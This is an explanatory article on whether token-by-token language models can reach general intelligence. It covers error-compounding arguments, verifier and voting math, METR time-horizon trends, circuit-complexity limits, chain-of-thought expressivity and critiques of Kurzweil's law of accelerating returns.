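# Limits of autoregressive language models for reaching general intelligence, and critiques of the law of accelerating returns

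## What the two disputes are about

An autoregressive language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude grew out of this technique. Researchers disagree about whether it can lead to general intelligence, loosely defined as competence at most tasks people can do, including learning new ones. The best-known sceptic is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist and thinks the technique will fall well short of general intelligence.

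An older dispute is about technology as a whole. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress accelerates according to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His critics reply that the historical record shows no such law, or that each discovery makes the next one harder. Anyone who forecasts when general intelligence will arrive takes a position on both disputes, even if only implicitly.

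### How an autoregressive model works

A language model picks pieces of text, called tokens, from a fixed list. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. The list in Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) has about 262,000 entries.

Take the sentence "Cats chase mice", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

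| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Cats | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| Cats | chase | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Cats chase | mice | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the three steps: 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001. For a text of n tokens the general formula is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution over sequences. So writing the probabilities this way does not by itself put any pattern of text out of reach, however intricate. If autoregressive models have a ceiling, it must come from somewhere else: from what the network can compute in one step, say, or from its data or its training objective.

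The last column of the table gives the log loss of each token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. The losses add up to 6.908, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.001. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge collection of text, compute this loss at every position and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce it.

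The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that in the data "Cats chase" leads to "mice" half the time and to "birds" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives "mice" 0.9 and "birds" 0.1 has a higher loss, 1.20. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A large part of the dispute is about whether matching frequencies amounts to understanding anything.

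During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own predictions. This is called teacher forcing. Dieleman (2026) explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that the method caught on because it lets the Transformer (the standard network design) train on every position of a text in parallel and because it scales extremely well.

During generation, the model has no correct text to follow. It draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats. After "Cats" it may well draw "sleep" where the example had "chase", and everything that follows will then build on "sleep". The model can write a correction later, but it cannot go back and change the word. LeCun's well-known argument from this is that small chances of error compound as the text grows.

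### What current systems add

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. The systems people use do much more, and several of the additions change what an argument about "next-token prediction" can show.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changes the training objective from predicting the next token in the data to producing solutions that pass a test. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program tests each one (for example, by running the code or checking the proof), and training raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that passed. The model still produces one token at a time, but training can now favour a solution that nobody has written down.

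Developers also let the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which it can build on before answering. Google DeepMind counts such reasoning traces among the hallmarks of current frontier systems. With tools, the model writes a search query or code, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. A verifier, a program or process that checks whether a step or an answer is correct, can reject a failed attempt and have the model try again, so an error in one attempt need not reach the final answer.

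The input is no longer only text. Google's model page for *Gemma 4 31B* describes a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, that turns image patches and raw audio into the same kind of internal vectors as words and passes them all through one network. Other systems take in video. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists internet data, private datasets and synthetic data from other models among the training material, and describes a post-training stage that follows. The finished model outputs only text, but Anthropic also tests it on operating a computer, which is possible because software can turn written commands into clicks.

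### Do the leading models still generate token by token?

Today's commercial language models are probably autoregressive, though the companies make this hard to confirm. Anthropic's account of how it trained Fable 5.1 describes the data sources and training stages but not the architecture or the method of generation. Better evidence comes from researchers who know the rival methods. Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop one of those methods in 2022 before moving to image and video models, wrote in August 2026 that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive. His colleagues' DiffusionGemma report also describes autoregressive models as dominant in the field.

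Anyone can download and inspect the parameters of open-weight models, which makes their methods harder to keep secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. The leading proprietary models could still rely on an undisclosed change of method, but these researchers would have to have missed it or kept quiet about it.

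The main alternative to autoregression is diffusion. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, about twelve times on average, until it reads as text. That yields roughly 20 tokens per pass through the network and about 1,500 per second on a single high-end chip. Its output is somewhat worse than that of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google DeepMind converted it. One cause is that the model picks each token in a revision independently of its picks at the other positions, so neighbouring words can clash. DiffusionGemma still works from left to right across blocks, finishing each one and adding it to the context before starting the next.

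Autoregressive models can also generate several tokens at once. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts about eight tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) uses diffusion to draw several tokens at once from an autoregressive model's own distribution, up to three times as fast and with no loss of quality. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the much larger DiffusionGemma on every benchmark in the comparison. "One token at a time" therefore describes how a model defines its probabilities, but not always the order in which the hardware does the work. The slowness of sequential generation is an engineering problem, whereas an objection to the probabilities themselves would apply to Liu's model as much as to any other autoregressive model.

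### Three claims that people confuse

Critics of language models have defended at least three different positions, often in the same breath:

1. The training claim: a model trained only by next-token prediction cannot reach general intelligence.
2. The generation claim: no system that generates token by token can reach it, however its developers train it.
3. The core claim: no system with a language model at its core can reach it, whatever tools, verifiers or memory surround the model.

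The training claim is the easiest to defend but now matters least. Developers already add reinforcement learning, so proving the claim would not establish a limit on Claude or its competitors. The generation claim applies to these systems, but only the core claim would also rule out a pure diffusion language model. If a token-by-token system with reinforcement learning and a proof checker met some agreed standard of general intelligence, the generation and core claims would be false, but the training claim could still be true.

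LeCun's position is closest to the core claim. In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) told researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on large language models. This career advice is a little weaker than a claim that such models cannot reach human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he took a firmer position in July, saying that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

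LeCun objects to predicting raw tokens or pixels in full detail, not to step-by-step prediction. He wants to build on a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. His design applies that model autoregressively, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract representation instead of raw data, so it can ignore unpredictable details. He also wants the system to search for actions that achieve a goal, whereas he thinks current agents only produce the next likely action. Switching to diffusion would not meet his objection, because he puts diffusion models in the same generative family as language models. Both LeCun and the companies that sell language models have a stake in this dispute, since he has raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs,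 a company that builds the alternative.

### What counts as general intelligence

All three claims use the phrase "general intelligence", and the answer can depend on whose definition one takes.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) offer the most measurable definition. They count a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten parts, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and give each part 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Stronger models have been released since.

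The equal weights have odd effects. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved famous conjectures would earn nothing more there. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience, and a system perfect in every other respect would stay at 90% until it gained that ability. The test deliberately leaves out physical skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

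OpenAI's charter instead uses an economic standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. One with poor memory might use good notes to outperform most workers, while one that matched an educated adult on all ten abilities might outperform hardly anyone at their own job. A third family of definitions is based on learning. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had.

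LeCun objects to the term "general intelligence" itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that humans are not general. Evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and they feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are missing. The paper's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. The paper also argues that no system can be general over every possible task, because finite resources spread over unlimited tasks leave almost nothing for each.

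Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these. They seem right about actual brains, but the point matters less to forecasting than they suggest. A machine with the full range of human abilities would be just as important if everyone called that range specialised.

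Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and the standard is much higher than matching an educated adult. Some of the disagreement about language models comes from this difference in standards. LeCun asks why a machine that passes the bar exam cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. A model could score 100% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be unable to clear a dinner table.

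### Kurzweil's law, and where the disputes meet

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage produces more capable methods for creating the next. In his account, any single method grows exponentially only until it exhausts its potential, and then a new approach lets exponential growth continue.

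In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an online exchange, Kurzweil describes accelerating returns as a cascade of S-curves. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit. Vacuum tubes levelled off when engineers could not shrink them any further, and transistors took over. On this picture, a ceiling on autoregressive language models would be the top of one S-curve, where Kurzweil expects a new method to arrive, so it would not be an objection to his view.

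The two disputes are more independent than they look. LeCun thinks language models will fall short of general intelligence, but he also says there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans, because he expects another architecture to succeed. Someone else might think language models are sufficient and still reject Kurzweil's law. General intelligence would be substantially delayed only if language models fell short and a successor took decades or never came. The main question is therefore whether anything guarantees a successor, and how soon.

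Kurzweil holds that, as a rule, when one method is exhausted, the field shifts to another. The recent history of diffusion models suggests how disorderly this can be. Dieleman recounts that in 2023 researchers measured one type, continuous diffusion, as 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive model. Work on that type then almost stopped, perhaps because of this result and perhaps by chance, and revived only in 2026. Commercial demand for faster models contributed to the revival, which is the sort of pressure Kurzweil has in mind. But Dieleman also thinks that an idea's success can depend on how strongly researchers believe in it and how hard they try to make it work. If he is right, a successor to the language model could remain only a proposal for years while most of the money and talent go to the method that already works.

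## The argument that errors accumulate with every token

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models fits on one slide. He showed a version headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a New York University debate in March 2023, and repeated it in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025). Picture every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, in which the correct answers form a small subtree. Each time the model adds a token, there is a probability e that the token leads out of that subtree. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

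P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

For any fixed e above zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". This is an argument for the generation claim, since it concerns how a model produces text.

The chance of a correct answer, (1 − e)ⁿ, falls to one half at a length of n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) tokens, or about 0.69/e when e is small. This half-life is 69 tokens (a short paragraph) at an error rate of 1% per token, and 693 tokens (about a page) at 0.1%. A 1,000-token answer would be fully correct about once in 23,000 attempts at the 1% rate, and 37% of the time at the 0.1% rate.

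The same algebra can support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how long a task a model can finish at a given accuracy per step. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the length of task it can complete half the time grows tenfold. The formula therefore sets no limit on task length unless something stops e from falling, and LeCun's slide gives neither a value nor a lower bound for e.

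### Relaxing the assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes real systems. The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent and the model never recovers from an error. Each assumption can fail separately, with different results.

If the error rate varies from token to token, the chance of a correct answer is roughly exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)), where e₁ to eₙ are the rates at each token. If the rate is 1% at the first token, half that at the second, a third of it at the third and so on, an answer of a million tokens is still correct 87% of the time. Some decline is plausible, because early choices determine much of what follows. Once a programmer has named the variables and chosen the method, many of the remaining tokens are easy. But the rate could equally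 rise with length, and then (1 − e)ⁿ would overestimate the chance of a correct answer.

Dependence between errors matters just as much. Two models can each get 1% of their tokens wrong on average but differ greatly in how often their answers are faultless. If one makes errors independently at each token, its 1,000-token answers are almost never faultless. The other might misread one question in a hundred, get that whole answer wrong, and make no other mistakes, in which case it is right 99% of the time at any length. Real models presumably lie between these extremes. Clustered errors improve the odds of a faultless answer, but they make retries less useful, since a model that has misread a question may well misread it again.

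The assumption of no recovery does the most work. Miranda proposes replacing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run the two flows balance, so the share of time on track, s, satisfies s × e = (1 − s) × r, and therefore

s = r / (r + e).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the system is on track 91% of the time, and that figure no longer depends on length. With r = 0.001, it is on track only 9% of the time, so recovery has to be more likely than error for the system to be on track most of the time. Miranda suggests fitting both models to data on success and length to see which describes real systems better.

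Much of the disagreement comes from the word "error". It can mean any false step, and models make many of these but can correct them. For example, a model may write that 17 × 24 is 398, check the calculation, and give 408 as its answer. "Error" can also mean a token after which no continuation could be acceptable. Such errors are unrecoverable by definition, but they should be much rarer, because a model that can still write "that was wrong" can usually still correct its answer. LeCun's argument assumes that errors are as common as the first kind and as irreversible as the second. Both are true only in special cases, such as when an agent deletes a file or sends an email and a later correction comes too late.

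### What a verifier changes

A verifier lets a model recover from errors systematically. Suppose a perfect verifier checks every step, and the model has three independent tries at each. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability e³. At e = 0.01 that is one in a million, so a task of 10,000 steps succeeds 99% of the time. Without the verifier, the chance of success is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The retries add little computation, because the model averages only about 1.01 tries per step.

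Frequent checking is essential here. If the verifier checks only the finished answer, the model has to start again after every failure, and at e = 0.01 a task of 1,000 steps takes about 23,000 complete attempts on average. Retrying whole answers can eventually produce a correct one, but the expected computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A perfect verifier is also a strong assumption. If the verifier misses one wrong step in every hundred, the chance of completing 10,000 steps drops from 99% to about 36%. Extra tries then barely help, because nearly all the remaining failures are errors that the verifier has passed. They also don't help with a step that the model gets wrong every time.

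Formal proof comes closest to the ideal case because a program such as Lean can check every line. In November 2026 the Lean community certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. A process that made an average of one uncorrected error per million lines would have had about a 4 in 100 million chance of producing a text of that length without an error.

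### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly. But among models told to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

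So the error rate was not constant but rose as the task went on, which favors LeCun's argument. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen proportion of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled a long history well if it was correct, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But they still became less accurate when the history was full of errors. A plausible reason is that pretraining rewards likely continuations, and a run of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another.

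The team then repeated the test on Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The effect disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of imitating the text so far, or the models may have benefited from not seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that do not reason first, which supports the second explanation. Asking a model to check itself helped less and did not remove the problem.

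This result counts against the generation claim. The reasoning models still write one token at a time, so generating tokens in sequence cannot be the cause of self-conditioning. The result fits a weaker form of the training claim, that pretraining alone leaves a model poorly prepared for its own mistakes.

Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task is artificial. A model can also add numbers in groups, so a sum of 2,176 numbers does not require 2,176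 sequential steps.

A team at Cognizant AI Lab went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, November 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In earlier experiments with the same puzzle, language models broke down after a few hundred moves at most.

MAKER has no verifier. It hands each move to a fresh call of a small language model, which sees the current position and the strategy but not the long history, so it has no earlier mistakes to imitate. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by three votes, and it throws out replies whose length or format suggests confusion. If a single reply is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the wrong move wins such a vote with probability

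(1 − p)³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

For p = 0.998, the chance of an error at each step is about 8 in a billion, which gives a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped only marginally, but they compared whole answers, and by the end each attempt may have gone wrong in a different place. Voting on each step catches mistakes before later steps build on them. This requires that the correct answer be the most common one and that somebody can divide the task into small steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy, but in a research project, finding the right steps is a large part of the work.

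### METR's time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into countable steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, though, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

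The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. The AI agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a declining curve to the agent's success rates against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel.

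In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task collection from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of those estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
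| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. The new tasks give a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The difference matters for forecasts because horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old collection, METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days. The new collection lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

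Measurements at the upper end of the scale are also weak. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later Cotra called that forecast much too conservative, but described the benchmark as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

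*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also could not rule out that METR's stronger human testers may have taken on the harder tasks, a bias that might alter the trend itself.

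In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined how a task's difficulty for an AI changes with the time it takes a human. On METR's tasks, difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, but their result makes it risky to treat every doubling as an equal amount of progress.

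METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review.

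### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, with minutes of human work in place of tokens, and Ord found that it fitted METR's early results well. A natural explanation is that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

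If Ord is right, agents are less dependable than their 50% horizons suggest. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of one length would succeed only a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 43 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than 5 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

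Under the same model, though, e keeps falling as systems improve. Each time the horizon doubles, the failure rate per minute halves. That rate would have fallen from about 18% for GPT-4 to 0.2% for Opus 4.5, even though both systems generate text token by token. LeCun's formula may therefore describe how one agent's success declines with length but be of little use for predicting what the next agent can do.

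Ord's constant rate also looks too simple. It predicts that an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of half-hour ones, whereas Nguyen and Fithian find almost no increase in difficulty over that range. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, give another reason for doubt. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six successes in a row would happen on only one task in 64.

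GPT-5's failures therefore seem to come less from chance errors than from particular things it could not do. If so, a model should be more reliable on tasks it has mastered, but retries should help less than in the verifier calculation, which treated them as independent. If GPT-5 has failed a task five times, the sixth attempt is likely to fail as well.

### Where no verifier exists

LeCun's argument remains useful as a warning about errors that nobody catches. If e is the chance of such an error at each step, (1 − e)ⁿ is a reasonable first approximation of the chance of getting a long task right when each part relies on the earlier ones. If a research project depends on 50 judgements, each 98% likely to be sound, and there is no way to tell which have gone wrong, all 50 will be sound only 36% of the time. The same applies to human teams, language models and LeCun's own design, which is also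 autoregressive. People get through long projects because experiments, colleagues and customers expose mistakes, and AI systems can use much of the same feedback where it exists.

Models do worse where feedback is slow or vague. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy, and cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up. In METR's November update, models were also weaker on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

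In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap. Naam estimates METR-style horizons from models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, then compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect, and Naam acknowledges the objection that these figures might reflect impossible tasks.

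If a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible for any system, because the request is confused or the data do not exist, even a model that never made a mistake could not succeed more than 80% of the time. Its measured 80% horizon would be tiny, but not because of accumulating errors. Breaking down success rates by task length would help to distinguish the two causes, because impossible requests lower the rate even for short tasks, while accumulating errors lower it more as tasks get longer.

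## What a model can compute per token, and what written steps add

Even a model that never made a random error could fail at long problems, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then picks a token. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from other positions, a step called attention, and processes the result. A longer text requires more total computation, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. A model that must answer in one word uses the same layers for "Is 7 prime?" as for "Is 49,990,139,543 prime?"

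### Answering at once

Theorists study this limit by comparing the network to a circuit of logic gates. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that a certain kind of shallow circuit can solve. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. As the input length n increases, the number of gates may grow only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power such as n² or n³), and the depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay constant. With enough processors working in parallel, a TC0 problem therefore takes about the same time however long the input is.

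Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that each number inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The usual proof, outlined in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and then connects these circuits. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

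*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC0 includes multiplying, dividing and sorting whole numbers. TC0 seems to leave out problems in which each step depends on the one before. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a list of n swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A person can follow the ball by taking the swaps in order. A circuit of fixed depth has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of stages, and most theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can do this for lists of every length.

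Nobody has proved this, though. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC0 might even equal P, the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The bound also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large model may well follow a few dozen swaps without writing anything down. If the usual conjectures hold, it will fail on some longer list.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, which also makes Transformers practical to train on huge amounts of text. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar weakness.

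### What written steps add

The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. If the model can write down where the ball is after each swap, the task becomes a series of easy lookups. For example, if the ball is under cup 2 and cups 2 and 5 change places, the ball is now under cup 5. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text.

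Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of written steps adds to what a model can compute. The table combines their results with later ones from the survey. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of possible states, like the possible positions of the ball, and updates its current state as it reads each symbol.

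| Written steps for an input of length n | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The easy half of the result about P is that a model writing polynomially many tokens cannot solve problems outside P, because each token takes polynomial time to compute and the total time is therefore polynomial too. For the other half, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time.

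Each generated token records the Turing machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The model has no tape, so it adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there. The construction needs an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified Transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with circuits, using about one written token per gate.

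P covers most of what computer scientists regard as efficiently computable, so the TC0 limit is no longer a serious objection to models that reason in writing. The remaining difficulty is how much they would have to write. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps means a billion tokens, which would take almost four months to generate at 100 tokens per second. Merrill and Sabharwal think that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. Tools avoid much of this writing, because a model can write a short program and have ordinary software carry out the billion steps.

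Writing one token at a time is an advantage if the concern is shallow computation. An autoregressive model makes 256 successive passes to write 256 tokens, and each pass can build on the last. DiffusionGemma, the diffusion model described earlier, revises a 256-token block only about twelve times.

### Simple predictors that can compute anything

Written steps also extend what models simpler than the Transformer can compute. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even a linear predictor can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided it learns from examples that include the intermediate steps. A linear predictor scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones.

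The "exclusive or" of two bits, a and b, shows why written steps matter. It is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and no single weighted sum with a cut-off can compute it. A linear predictor can compute it by writing one intermediate token. The predictor first writes c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise, then answers 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Turning each sum into a definite token supplies the non-linear operation that the predictor lacks.

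The example and Malach's construction both use different weights for different tokens, whereas a real language model uses the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied predictors that reuse their weights, but the number of steps in their simulation of a circuit could grow exponentially with the circuit's depth.

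In October 2026, Magen, Joshi and Vardi removed that obstacle in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. A neuron here is one weighted sum followed by a simple function, such as a cut-off. They proved that a single neuron, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s². The same weights slide along the text as it grows, so a weight meant for one gate can interfere with another. Magen and colleagues prevent this by placing the weights at positions whose pairwise gaps are all different, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7. They also trained one neuron to reproduce the internal calculations of an image-recognition network, and it agreed with the network on about 99% of test images.

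Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested an existing language model, Meta's Llama 4, in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. Their proof uses a Lag system, a very simple computer that repeatedly applies rules to a string of symbols. Each rule reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes the first. A set of 1,857 such rules is enough to run any program. The researchers found a prompt that makes Llama 4 apply every rule correctly, so repeating the process can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and text.

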